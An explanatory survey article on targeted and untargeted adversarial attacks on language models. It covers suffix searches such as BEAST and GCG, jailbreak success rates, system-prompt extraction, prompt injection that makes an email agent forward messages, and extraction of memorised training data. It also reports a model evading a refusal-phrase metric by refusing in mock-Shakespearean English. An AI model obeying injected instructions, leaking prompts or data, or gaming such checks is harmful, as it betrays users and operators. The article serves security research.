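# Targeted and Untargeted Adversarial Attacks on Language Models: Extracting Confidential Content and Inducing False Output

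## What targeted and untargeted attacks are

An adversarial attack on a language model is an input, or a document the model reads, made to cause behaviour the model's operator does not want. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies also build them into search engines, email clients and programming tools. An attack is targeted if it succeeds only when the model produces an output, or a kind of output, that the attacker chose in advance, such as a particular record or a particular falsehood. An attack is untargeted if any output from a broad class will do, such as any wrong answer or any passage the model has retained from its training.

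Both targeted and untargeted attacks can extract confidential content or induce false output. An attacker may try to extract any secrets a model holds, with no particular one in mind, or may decide beforehand which falsehood the model should produce. The two terms became familiar in research on image classifiers, where the harm under study was a wrong label, and they fit less neatly in research on text.

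### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. To produce an answer, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this for each token of the answer. In *LLM Security*, a survey of attacks and defences, Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025) write F(T) for the complete text that a model generates from an input text T. The pick is usually partly random, so the same T can produce different answers.

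Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it collected from the web. They then train it further on example answers and on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make it follow instructions and partly to make it refuse dangerous requests. The first stage has two side effects that matter to attackers. The model retains some of its training text closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. It also becomes good at producing plausible continuations, which may not be true. A hallucination is fluent output that is false, or unfaithful to the text supplied to the model. Hallucinations also happen without an attacker, so it is harder to tell when an attack has caused one.

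A model can draw only on its context and on what training has left in its weights (the numbers that make up the network). The context is all the text the model is given when it answers, including instructions, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. It normally opens with a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025, gives the example of a financial assistant whose system prompt tells it to be helpful and concise. When a user asks about a company's net income in one quarter and then about its cash flow, the software fetches the company's results announcements from a database and adds them to the context. Using fetched documents to answer is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).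 It lets an operator change what a system has information about without retraining the model.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by reading email, opening web pages or running code. The software around the model turns its output into an action, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again for the next step. The context therefore comes to contain text from many sources, including some that strangers can write to.

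All this material reaches the model through one channel, and nothing reliably separates the instructions from the data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language model applications to this fact. They liken it to the flaw behind SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. An attacker who is the user puts the hostile text directly into the conversation. In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user or operator hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the user. For example, a hidden instruction can cause a model inside an email client to forward messages to the attacker. Sending confidential data out of a system to an attacker is called exfiltration.

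Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send queries and see the responses. Grey-box access falls between the two, and the attacker may know the model's architecture but not its weights. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, describe black-box access as the most common in practice. However, insiders at the developer have white-box access, and so does everyone else once a developer publishes the weights.

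White-box tests are useful even when no outsider has a system's weights, because they show how the system performs in the worst case. Keeping the weights secret also doesn't fully protect a system. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun et al., 2023) describes how an attacker with black-box access can build a substitute model from the system's replies, develop an attack on the substitute, and try it on the original in the hope that it also works there.

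### The two conditions in image classification

An image classifier takes a picture x and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Let f(x) be the class with the highest probability and y the correct class. The attacker looks for a picture x′ that differs very little from x and that the classifier gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first pointing out that such pictures exist. The attacker's goal comes in two versions:

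- Untargeted: f(x′) ≠ y.
- Targeted: f(x′) = y′, where y′ is a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance.

In both versions, x′ has to stay close to x. Carlini and Wagner measure closeness by the number of pixels that change, the Euclidean distance between the two pictures, or the largest change to any single value in the picture. Without this requirement the problem would be trivial, because an attacker who wanted the label "cat" could submit a picture of a cat.

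Any x′ that meets the targeted condition also meets the untargeted one, since y′ differs from y, but the reverse is not true. On ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, a targeted attack succeeds with only one label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any of 999. Carlini and Wagner therefore call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" and leave them out of their study. They describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate way to run a targeted attack against every wrong class and keep the closest result. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the target. For example, an image of a spaniel is presumably easier to get classified as a terrier than as a teapot. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

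If there are only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because each input has only one wrong class. The direction of the error can still matter. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless.

Carlini and Wagner also point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who can pick the easiest target needs to change nothing in 20% of cases, because the classifier is already wrong. This point has become more important for language models, which hallucinate even when no one is attacking them. We can learn little from a count of wrong answers under an untargeted attack unless we know how many would have been wrong without it.

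Some early work divided the goals more finely. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) lists four of them:

- lowering the classifier's confidence in its answer;
- changing the answer to any other class;
- producing some input that lands in a chosen class;
- moving a particular given input into a chosen class.

The first does not require a wrong label. All four concern the integrity of the classifier's output, and none involves secrets. In this literature, targeted and untargeted attacks were two degrees of the same harm. The habit of associating one with theft and the other with error came later.

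### What changes when the output is free text

A classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 possible outputs, while a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different strings of twenty tokens. This makes the condition f(x′) ≠ y nearly useless on its own. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and y is the string "Canberra", the reply "It's Canberra" meets the condition even though it is correct. Requests for a summary, a poem or advice have no single right answer. A person or a program must therefore judge whether the reply is wrong, so the measured success of an attack depends partly on the judge.

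The targeted condition, by contrast, is too strict. It is easy to check whether a reply equals a fixed string y′, but attackers seldom need an exact string. Shayegani and colleagues describe a dishonest seller who plants text or images on a product page to make someone's shopping assistant more likely to recommend the product. The seller has chosen the outcome in advance but does not care how the recommendation is worded.

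Both conditions can be repaired by replacing the label with a set S of outputs that would satisfy the attacker. The attack succeeds if F(x′) belongs to S. Because the model picks its tokens partly by chance, the natural measure of an attack is its probability of success. In a targeted attack S is narrow, or at least specifically chosen beforehand, and in an untargeted attack it is broad. S could be a single sentence, every sentence that recommends a certain product, every false answer to a given question, or every false statement on any subject. In image classification there was little reason to consider any set between one label and all the wrong ones. Text allows a continuous range, with no obvious point where targeted attacks stop and untargeted ones begin, though the terms remain useful for the clear cases at either end.

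Attacks on language models also loosen the requirement that the altered input stay close to the original. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount, but text comes in discrete units, and a reader may notice even one changed word. Some attacks on text keep a version of this requirement by altering only a few characters or by paraphrasing a question so that the right answer stays the same. Others have no original x to stay close to. For example, a user who wants to see a hidden system prompt can type anything. Carlini and Wagner had already described a similar case in speech recognition, where attackers can make sounds that the software recognizes as a command but that people do not hear as speech. They remark that these sounds are strictly speaking not adversarial examples, because they do not resemble the original input. Many attacks on language models would not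 qualify by that standard either, but researchers now use the term more broadly.

### Which property an attack harms

Computer security has long used three properties to describe what is bad about outputs like those in S, whatever the size of S. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that a system's output is what it should be and no attacker has corrupted it. Availability means that users can get timely, usable service. Researchers who study attacks on machine learning tend to say "privacy" where security engineers would say "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues do the same, and explain that "privacy" has come to cover both the exposure of training data and the theft of information about the model itself, such as its weights.

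For generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, they distinguish four goals that an attacker may have.

In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts other people's access to a system or its functions. For example, the attacker can hide text on a web page that instructs the model to do a long, pointless task before answering, or not to use its search tool.

In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail at its intended purpose and produce output that serves the attacker's objective. Vassilev and colleagues mention false summaries of documents, the suppression of certain sources, and recommendations of fraudulent products. They point out that such attacks exploit users' trust in these systems.

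In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted or proprietary information, such as the training data, the documents in a RAG database, the system prompt, or the model's weights and architecture. The category also includes membership inference, judging whether a given text was in a model's training data. This may give the attacker no new text, but it can still be harmful. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained on health records, where learning that a text was probably in the training data can reveal something about a patient.

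In the last goal, misuse enablement, the attacker gets around restrictions the owner has placed on the system's use, such as training that leads a model to refuse requests for harmful material. This goal has no counterpart among the three traditional properties.

These are goals and should not be confused with techniques. In the index to the NIST taxonomy, prompt injection appears under all four.

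Whether a false output counts as an integrity violation depends on whose objective it serves. Vassilev and colleagues expressly exclude failures that arise without an adversary, giving inaccuracy as their example. A chatbot that invents a court case in reply to an honest question has a defect, but nobody has attacked it. If someone had planted a document to make the chatbot invent that case, it would be an integrity violation.

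The definition arguably covers an attacker who wants the model to be wrong and does not care how, since error is then the attacker's objective, but the examples are mostly of attackers with something particular to gain. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition that covers this case more clearly. An attacker compromises integrity, under that definition, by manipulating a model into incorrect or biased output that undermines its reliability.

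A second distinction is between integrity and availability. For language models, it is simpler to count induced false answers as integrity violations, however many there are, and to keep availability for cases in which users cannot get timely, usable service. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), a paper about corrupting a classifier's training data, instead counts an increase in classification error as an availability violation. It reserves integrity for malicious activity that escapes detection while the system otherwise works normally. This makes some sense, since a chatbot that was wrong about everything would be as useless as one that was switched off. Applied to language models, however, the scheme would move an attack from one category to the other depending on how many answers it spoiled.

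### Two questions and four cases

How specific the attacker's goal is and which property the attack harms are separate questions, and an answer to one does not fix the answer to the other. For confidentiality and integrity, crossing them gives four cases:

| | Harms confidentiality | Harms integrity |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | The phone number of a named person | A wrong answer chosen in advance |
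| **Untargeted** | Any memorised text | Any wrong answer |

In a targeted attack, the attacker seeks a specific output. For example, an attacker can try to extract a named person's phone number from a model's training data by supplying a phrase that names the person and stops where the number would follow. In an untargeted attack, an attacker who will take any memorised text has the model generate a large amount of output, then searches it for passages that probably came from the training data. Smith and colleagues note that much of the extracted text may be uninteresting. Attacks that induce false output can also be of either kind. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer might plant a document in a RAG system's database so that the model gives that answer to a certain question, while one who wants any wrong answer might reword questions until the model makes a mistake.

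Researchers have demonstrated both untargeted attacks that extract confidential content and targeted attacks that induce false output. The usual pairing of targeted attacks with extraction and untargeted attacks with false output leaves out these two kinds and covers only the top left and bottom right of the table.

The relation that Carlini and Wagner described still holds within each column. A phone number that the model has memorised is one piece of memorised text among many, and a chosen wrong answer is one wrong answer among many, so the untargeted goal is easier to satisfy. But the definitions don't imply that a model outputs memorised text more readily than it makes mistakes, or the other way round. If targeted extraction has a low success rate in one experiment and untargeted error has a high one in another, the gap may reflect the property under attack, the narrowness of the goal,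 or both.

The two targeted cells differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer can write it down beforehand, but one who wants a phone number can only describe it, because they don't yet know the number. This limits how they can search for an input that works. It also makes success harder to recognise, because the model can hallucinate a number that looks exactly like a leaked one but discloses nothing. Vassilev and colleagues describe a related fault. When users ask models to repeat private details from the context, the replies can attribute the information to the wrong person.

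Some attacks violate both integrity and confidentiality. When a malicious email causes an agent to forward its user's messages, integrity fails because the agent is working for the attacker, and confidentiality fails because the messages reach someone not entitled to see them. Vassilev and colleagues describe such cases as a blend. Such an attack is best classified by what the attacker is after, which here is the messages. Availability could be added as a third category, since an attacker may make an entire system useless or block just one of its tools.

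The motive for attacks in the integrity column can be unclear, because a user who types a misleading question and gets a wrong answer has mostly harmed himself. An induced error usually hurts someone else only if the attacker has some control over text that enters another person's context, or if the user passes the answer on. Many experiments with altered questions are better understood as tests of robustness. One reason Shayegani and colleagues give for studying adversarial inputs is that such inputs reveal a system's worst-case behaviour, even where nobody expects a real attacker.

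Jailbreaks fall outside the table's categories. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The content is what the user wanted, and it may be accurate and need not be confidential. Shayegani and colleagues contrast jailbreaks, which bring out unsafe output, with attacks on classifiers, which induce errors. A separate category for jailbreaks is more informative because they mostly put third parties at risk, and they neither reveal a secret nor mislead anyone. Still, there is some case for calling them integrity violations, since a model that breaks its operator's rules is not producing the output it should.

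A jailbreak normally seeks a specific harmful output, the answer to one forbidden request, but it can also be a means to another end. Shayegani and colleagues recount that after ChatGPT stopped giving out people's email addresses in reply to direct requests, researchers used a multi-step jailbreak to obtain private information from it. In that case the jailbreak was the method, and the harm was a loss of confidentiality.

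### How usage varies

Authors disagree about what "targeted" and "untargeted" describe. In October 2023, Shayegani and colleagues applied the terms to the model's output, much as in the image literature. A targeted attack seeks a specific class or text string, and an untargeted attack seeks any erroneous classification or generation. Taken literally, this definition excludes untargeted extraction, because memorised text may well be a perfect copy and so is not an erroneous output in the ordinary sense.

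Privacy surveys use "targeted" and "untargeted" to distinguish attempts to recover specific training text from attempts to recover any of it. Smith and colleagues define a targeted extraction attack as one that starts from a prefix the attacker already has, such as the opening of a private email, and tries to recover the text that followed it, while an untargeted attack tries to recover any memorised text. Both harm confidentiality without involving a false answer.

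Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal use both senses of "targeted" in one survey. For adversarial inputs, a targeted attack adds trigger tokens to an input so that F(trigger + T) equals a text the attacker has chosen. For data extraction, a targeted attack recovers the continuation of a known prefix. The attempt to extract a named person's phone number is targeted in the second sense but not the first, because the attacker doesn't know the number and so can't choose it as the output. A definition covers both uses if it lets the attacker choose either an exact output or a kind of output.

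Many automated jailbreak methods search for an input that makes the model begin its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, here is". Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Untargeted Jailbreak Attack*, call those methods targeted. They call their own method untargeted because it searches for any reply that is likely to be unsafe, rather than a fixed string. In a later version, *NonTextual Target Attack*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped "untargeted" from the name, though they still describe the fixed-phrase methods as targeted. The new name is better because their formal statement of the goal requires the altered prompt to preserve the meaning of the original request, so the attacker still wants a harmful answer to a particular question, in any wording. If an attack is targeted whenever the attacker chooses the kind of output in advance, this is a targeted attack with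 a broad S.

In an older sense, "targeted" describes which inputs an attack is meant to affect. In the taxonomy of *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), an attack is targeted if it focuses on one or a few samples, such as a specific spam email that the attacker wants to get past a filter, and indiscriminate if it covers a wider set. To describe how inputs go wrong, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* introduced a separate term, error specificity, which is specific if the attacker wants a certain wrong class and generic if any wrong class will do. *Wild Patterns* (2017) makes the same distinction and avoids using "targeted" for error specificity because it can be confused with the older sense.

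The NIST glossary still uses the older sense, defining a targeted poisoning attack as one that changes a model's predictions on a small number of chosen samples. With both senses in use, the same attack can get opposite labels. If an attacker wants a system to give one particular person bad answers, but doesn't care which bad answers, the attack is untargeted as Shayegani and colleagues use the term and targeted as *Wild Patterns* uses it.

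## One search method, several attack goals

An automated attack on a language model usually has two parts, a search that proposes inputs and a scoring function that ranks them by how well they serve the attacker's goal. By changing the scoring function, an attacker can use the same search for a targeted attack, an untargeted attack or an attack on privacy.

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute*, Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues (2024) used one search method, BEAST (Beam Search-based Adversarial Attack), to jailbreak chatbots, make them give more wrong answers, and help judge whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers have built stronger searches since the paper appeared in February 2024, but it remains a clear example of how the three goals relate.

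### How the search works

BEAST adds a suffix to the user's message, a string of extra tokens meant to change the reply. It builds the suffix one token at a time. The target model itself predicts what might come next in the user's message, and the program draws k tokens at random according to those predictions. Each of them begins a possible suffix. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Extend every suffix on the list with k possible next tokens, again drawn from the model's predictions. This gives k × k candidates.
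2. Score each candidate with the chosen function.
3. Keep the k candidates with the lowest scores and discard the rest.

With k set to 15, each round produces 225 candidates, and a suffix of forty tokens takes 39 rounds after the first token. The program returns the best-scoring suffix it has found, whatever its length. It examines only a tiny part of the possible suffixes and may discard an opening that would have led to a better one, so a working suffix may exist even if BEAST finds none.

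A larger k makes the search wider and slower, and the suffixes become less readable because they contain more unlikely tokens. Sadasivan and colleagues jailbroke Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chatbot with seven billion parameters, on 66% of requests in ten seconds each with k = 3, and on 98% in 2.65 minutes each with k = 15.

Zou and colleagues published the best-known search of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023. GCG starts with a complete suffix and swaps its tokens, using gradients to estimate which swaps would help. Calculating those gradients requires white-box access to the model's weights, and the resulting suffixes are mostly gibberish. BEAST needs only the model's next-token probabilities. It chooses tokens from the model's own predictions, so its suffixes look somewhat more like ordinary text, which helps them get past filters that reject improbable prompts.

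### The two scoring functions

Both scoring functions use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text. For a reply of d tokens t₁, …, t_d to a prompt x, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/d) × Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

where p(tᵢ | …) is the probability the model gives to each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. Multiplying the d probabilities together and raising the product to the power −1/d gives the same number. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 4 means that it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

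In the targeted attack, the attacker chooses the reply, typically a phrase of agreement, and BEAST looks for a suffix that minimises the reply's perplexity. For example, if the reply has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8 without a suffix, their product is 0.004 and the perplexity is 6.30. If a suffix raises the probabilities to 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, the product rises to 0.288 and the perplexity falls to 1.51. Most of the gain comes from the first token, because without the suffix the model was very unlikely to begin by agreeing but fairly likely to continue once it had begun.

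The untargeted attack has no chosen reply. The model generates a reply to each candidate prompt, and BEAST searches for a suffix that maximises that reply's perplexity. Since the loop keeps the lowest scores, the scoring function is the negative perplexity. Suppose the model's usual three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, which gives a perplexity of 1.16. If a suffix leads to a different reply with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the perplexity rises to 3.47 because the model's predictions are less certain.

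The second function doesn't measure truth, so high perplexity is only a proxy for falsehood. A reply can be improbable because it is false, oddly worded, off topic or written in the voice of a fictional character. A model that has learned a common misconception may also give a false reply a high probability. If a model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia, this attack would score the mistake poorly and keep searching.

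The targeted function can also be a proxy for the attacker's goal. If the attacker wants a particular web address in the reply, a low perplexity for that address is very close to that goal. But in a jailbreak, the attacker wants the harmful content that should follow the phrase of agreement, and the function doesn't score that content.

### Jailbreaks with a chosen reply

For the jailbreak test, Sadasivan and colleagues used the first hundred requests from AdvBench, which pairs each harmful request with an opening phrase of agreement. They allowed one minute per request on a single graphics processor (GPU). The attack succeeded on 89% of requests against Vicuna-7B, compared with 7% without a suffix. Against LLaMA-2-7B, a chat model from Meta with much more safety training, it succeeded on 9%, compared with 0% without a suffix. A second minute raised the success rate only to 96% on Vicuna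 and 12% on LLaMA-2.

The rival methods did worse when limited to one minute. PAIR, in which another language model writes and revises the jailbreaks, reached 46% on Vicuna and 2% on LLaMA-2. A gradient-based search that also aims for readable suffixes needed over an hour per request to reach 70% on Vicuna. BEAST scored 99% or 100% on Guanaco, Falcon and Pythia, but these models complied with at least 93% of the requests without an attack, so we can learn little from those figures.

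The researchers used a lenient criterion of success, drawing five replies to each prompt and counting a jailbreak if at least one reply contained no phrase from a list of typical refusals, such as "I cannot". *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much phrase matching can inflate a result. When the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B was attacked with GCG, phrase matching gave a success rate of 93.3%, but GPT-4o, judging whether the replies were harmful, put it at 62.6%. BEAST's figures for Vicuna look sounder. Sadasivan and colleagues showed 50 replies from the k = 15 attack to crowd workers, who found that the model had been jailbroken in 96% of cases, close to the 98% from phrase matching.

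The same search can also find suffixes that work on many requests, by adding up the scores for ten requests at each step. The resulting suffixes jailbroke Vicuna-7B on 84% of eighty requests not used in the search. An attacker with such a suffix doesn't need to run the search again for each new request.

### More wrong answers

The untargeted test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. For each question, crowd workers saw the correct answer, the model's reply to the plain question, and its reply to the question with BEAST's suffix. They judged whether each reply agreed with the correct answer and whether the second reply was relevant to the original question. Sadasivan and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to make the same judgments.

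| Model | Rater | Wrong without suffix | Wrong with suffix | Irrelevant with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | People | 37.33% | 52% | 22% |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-4 | 46.5% | 67% | 54.5% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | People | 41% | 53% | 2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | GPT-4 | 55.5% | 68.5% | 40% |

Wrong answers rose by about 15 percentage points on Vicuna and 12 on LLaMA-2 according to the human ratings, which Sadasivan and colleagues treat as the standard. The gap between these increases and the 89% for jailbreaks doesn't show that inducing errors is harder, because the jailbreak rate started near zero, while both models were already wrong on more than a third of these questions.

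GPT-4 also found more wrong answers with the suffix, by 20.5 and 13 points. However, it disagreed sharply with the human raters about relevance, especially for LLaMA-2. This matters because a reply that ignores the question would probably count as wrong. On Vicuna, irrelevant replies could account for the entire rise in errors. On LLaMA-2, they could by GPT-4's ratings but not by those of the human raters, who judged only 2% of replies irrelevant. Sadasivan and colleagues don't report how often replies were irrelevant without a suffix.

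A more serious gap is that the experiment compared questions with an optimised suffix to questions with no suffix, and had no control with a random suffix. Forty tokens of near-nonsense might confuse a small model however an attacker chose them. The experiment shows that BEAST's suffixes increase errors, but we can't tell how much of the increase is due to the scoring function. One could test this by running the same loop but keeping candidates at random, then comparing the error rates.

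The published examples vary in how clearly they show hallucination. In the clearest success, Vicuna first said correctly that watermelon seeds are generally safe to eat, but with a suffix it said that just a few could be fatal. In another, a suffix led LLaMA-2 to discuss vampires in the voice of an eccentric scholar, which is odd but may not be what most people mean by a hallucination.

Some suffixes changed the question. One question was about crime rates "in this area", without naming an area. Without the suffix, Vicuna replied that it had no such information. The suffix added requests for housing prices, restaurants and a detailed description of the area, and Vicuna then described a block in San Francisco. Another question was about how people can contact the dead. Its suffix included a request for religious practices, and LLaMA-2 listed some, mostly as things that people believe. Such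 replies differ from the reference answer partly because they answer a different question. A later attack, SECA, only rewords the question, so the right answer stays the same.

### A privacy test with no chosen output

One common test for membership inference measures a text's perplexity, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to their training text. Another, called Min-k%, uses only the least probable tokens in the text. Sadasivan and colleagues expected that a highly probable continuation would be easier to find for text from the training data than for other text, so they used BEAST to add a suffix that made the whole text as probable as possible, and combined the result with each test.

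They tried this on seven models with a hundred passages from Wikipedia, some written before the models' training and some after. They measured the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On average, BEAST raised the perplexity test from 58.6% to 59.9% and Min-k% from 56.4% to 59.1%. These are small gains for a sample of a hundred, though the perplexity test improved at least slightly on every model. The largest change was a drop on LLaMA-2-7B, where adding BEAST cut Min-k% from 69.7%, the best result in the comparison, to 58.3%.

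The formula printed for this test has a minus sign in front of the perplexity, which contradicts the text around it. Because the loop keeps the lowest scores, this formula would make BEAST search for the least probable suffix. Sadasivan and colleagues write that the aim is to minimise perplexity, and that BEAST here amounts to ordinary beam search, a standard method for generating probable text, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

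They call this attack untargeted, which describes its scoring function better than the attacker's goal. The scoring function does not specify a particular output, but the attack threatens the confidentiality of one specific text. The attacker learns about that text from the model's probabilities, without needing a reply.

### Extraction, misdirection and denial of service

Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) applied a single search method, GCG, to a wider range of goals in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, published the same month. They ran it for 500 to 3,000 steps, mostly against LLaMA-2-7B. For most goals, they measured success by how much of the target text appeared in the reply, averaged over fifty replies.

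One goal was to extract a system prompt that the model was told to keep secret. An attacker who doesn't know the prompt can't use it as the target in the scoring function. Geiping and colleagues instead optimised on a collection of other system prompts. At each step the target was whichever prompts were then in the context, so the search favoured attack strings that make the model repeat any prompt. The best string recovered 90.4% of the text of prompts not used in the search. A version that also had the model email the prompt to the attacker, through a fictional email tool, scored 54.7%.

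Other goals involved false or misleading output. In one test, a car dealer's chatbot had a system prompt forbidding refunds, and a 64-token attack made it promise one every time. In another, the model stated falsehoods chosen by the attacker about the president and capital of the United States, with a score of 83%. A third attack used only Chinese characters. Someone who can't read Chinese might paste the text into a chatbot for translation and get back a link the attacker chose. Of the three attacks, this one most clearly harms someone other than the operator.

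Geiping and colleagues also attacked availability. They used a short greeting repeated 24 times as the target reply, and the average length of the model's replies rose from 128 tokens to 6,019. The model soon switched from repeating the greeting to producing gibberish and failed to stop, which is just as useful to an attacker who wants to waste computing power. A stricter limit on reply length would have contained the damage.

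The scoring function in that last attack specified an exact reply, although any very long reply would have met the goal. A scoring function can also be less specific than the attacker's goal. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak scoring function that specifies no reply. It favors prompts that spread the model's probability as evenly as possible over the tokens that could begin the reply. A safety-trained model normally puts most of that probability on the start of a refusal, so spreading it out makes other openings more likely, including some that lead to a harmful answer. When the researchers drew fifty replies per request from Llama 3.1 8B, GCG produced at least one harmful reply for 84% of requests with this function and 79% with the usual phrase of agreement as the target. With a single reply per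 request, the rates were 29% with this function and 37% with the phrase.

Whatever the attacker's goal, a search will exploit any difference between that goal and the score it optimises. Geiping and colleagues tried a scoring function that penalised a list of standard refusal phrases. The search found a suffix that made LLaMA-2 avoid every phrase on the list by refusing in mock-Shakespearean English.

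### Optimised suffixes on newer models

Searching for a suffix that makes a model begin its response with a chosen phrase is now the standard automated form of targeted attack. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes GCG as the foundation of many later methods. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), a refinement of GCG, lists several recent variants that change the target phrase, the starting point or the position of the added tokens. BEAST also remains in use. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) includes it among the attacks for testing a new kind of safety training, and *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) uses it to add suffixes to test questions to help measure a model's capabilities.

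BEAST performs poorly as a jailbreak on newer models under a stricter test. Beyer and colleagues used a judge model to score how harmful each reply was, and drew one reply per request. BEAST succeeded on 9% of requests with Google's Gemma 3 1B and 21% with Llama 3.1 8B. Without BEAST's suffix, the same requests succeeded 8% and 16% of the time, so the attack added little. On Gemma, repeating the plain request was more effective than adding the suffix. A hundred replies to each plain request included a harmful one for 32% of requests, compared with 27% for fifty replies with the suffix. These figures may be too high, since human labellers agreed with only 59% of the judge's positive verdicts on single replies.

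GCG does better, though mainly on small models. Using GPT-4o as judge, Tan and colleagues measured success rates of 62.6% on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They suggest that larger models are harder to search. But they also kept the search fairly short to save computing time, and because the three models come from different developers, the results can't separate the effect of size from that of training.

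Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, warn against reading low success rates as evidence of safety. White-box attacks on image classifiers could break practically any undefended model, so a failed attack was some evidence that the defence worked. Searches over text are much weaker, because tokens are discrete and the number of combinations grows exponentially with length. As of February 2025, skilled people still found jailbreaks that automated methods missed.

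Later results support the warning. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested BEAST on a version of Llama-3-8B trained to resist prompt injection. Ordinary BEAST succeeded on none of twenty examples, but a version that started from suffixes found on earlier checkpoints of the model succeeded on 80% of them.

In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed the searches, mostly by combining and tuning 33 published methods. Each search tried to force a model to output random ten-token strings, and its loss measured how improbable the string remained for the model under attack. BEAST came fifth from the bottom among the published methods, with an average loss of 13.58, compared with 4.43 for GCG and 1.85 for the agents' best search. This test puts BEAST at a disadvantage because BEAST can only use suffixes that the model itself is fairly likely to write. The agents' searches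 also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a much larger model trained to resist prompt injection. The best one made it output a chosen word on all fifty test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method.

All of the agents' methods need the model's weights, so they pose less danger to closed systems unless the suffixes transfer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested this with GCG suffixes optimised on the small open model Qwen3-4B. On that model, suffixes made for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time, and suffixes made for many tasks 47.5%. On larger Qwen3 models, the rates were between about 22% and 36%. The suffixes largely failed against other developers' models. The main exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they succeeded 1.9% and 7.7% of the time.

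## Extracting text memorised in training

An attacker can often extract text from a model's training data without an optimised suffix, because models reproduce some of it in response to ordinary prompts. Recognising the memorised text among the model's other output can be harder than getting the model to produce it.

### Why models memorise, and how researchers measure it

A language model can get better at predicting its training text by storing passages word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that large models store some passages this way even when, on average, they predict new text almost as well as their training text. Many researchers had thought that large models would rarely do so, because of this small average difference and because the models pass over an enormous amount of text only a few times. The paper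 grades memorisation by k, the number of training documents that contain the passage. A phone number that appears on a single page may be secret, unlike a software licence that appears in thousands of documents.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises earlier findings that a passage is easier to extract when the model is large, when the training data repeat the passage, and when the prompt contains more of the text that came before it. A larger model can store more text, and each repetition pushes the weights towards the same tokens. A longer prompt matches fewer places in the training data, which leaves less doubt about what comes next.

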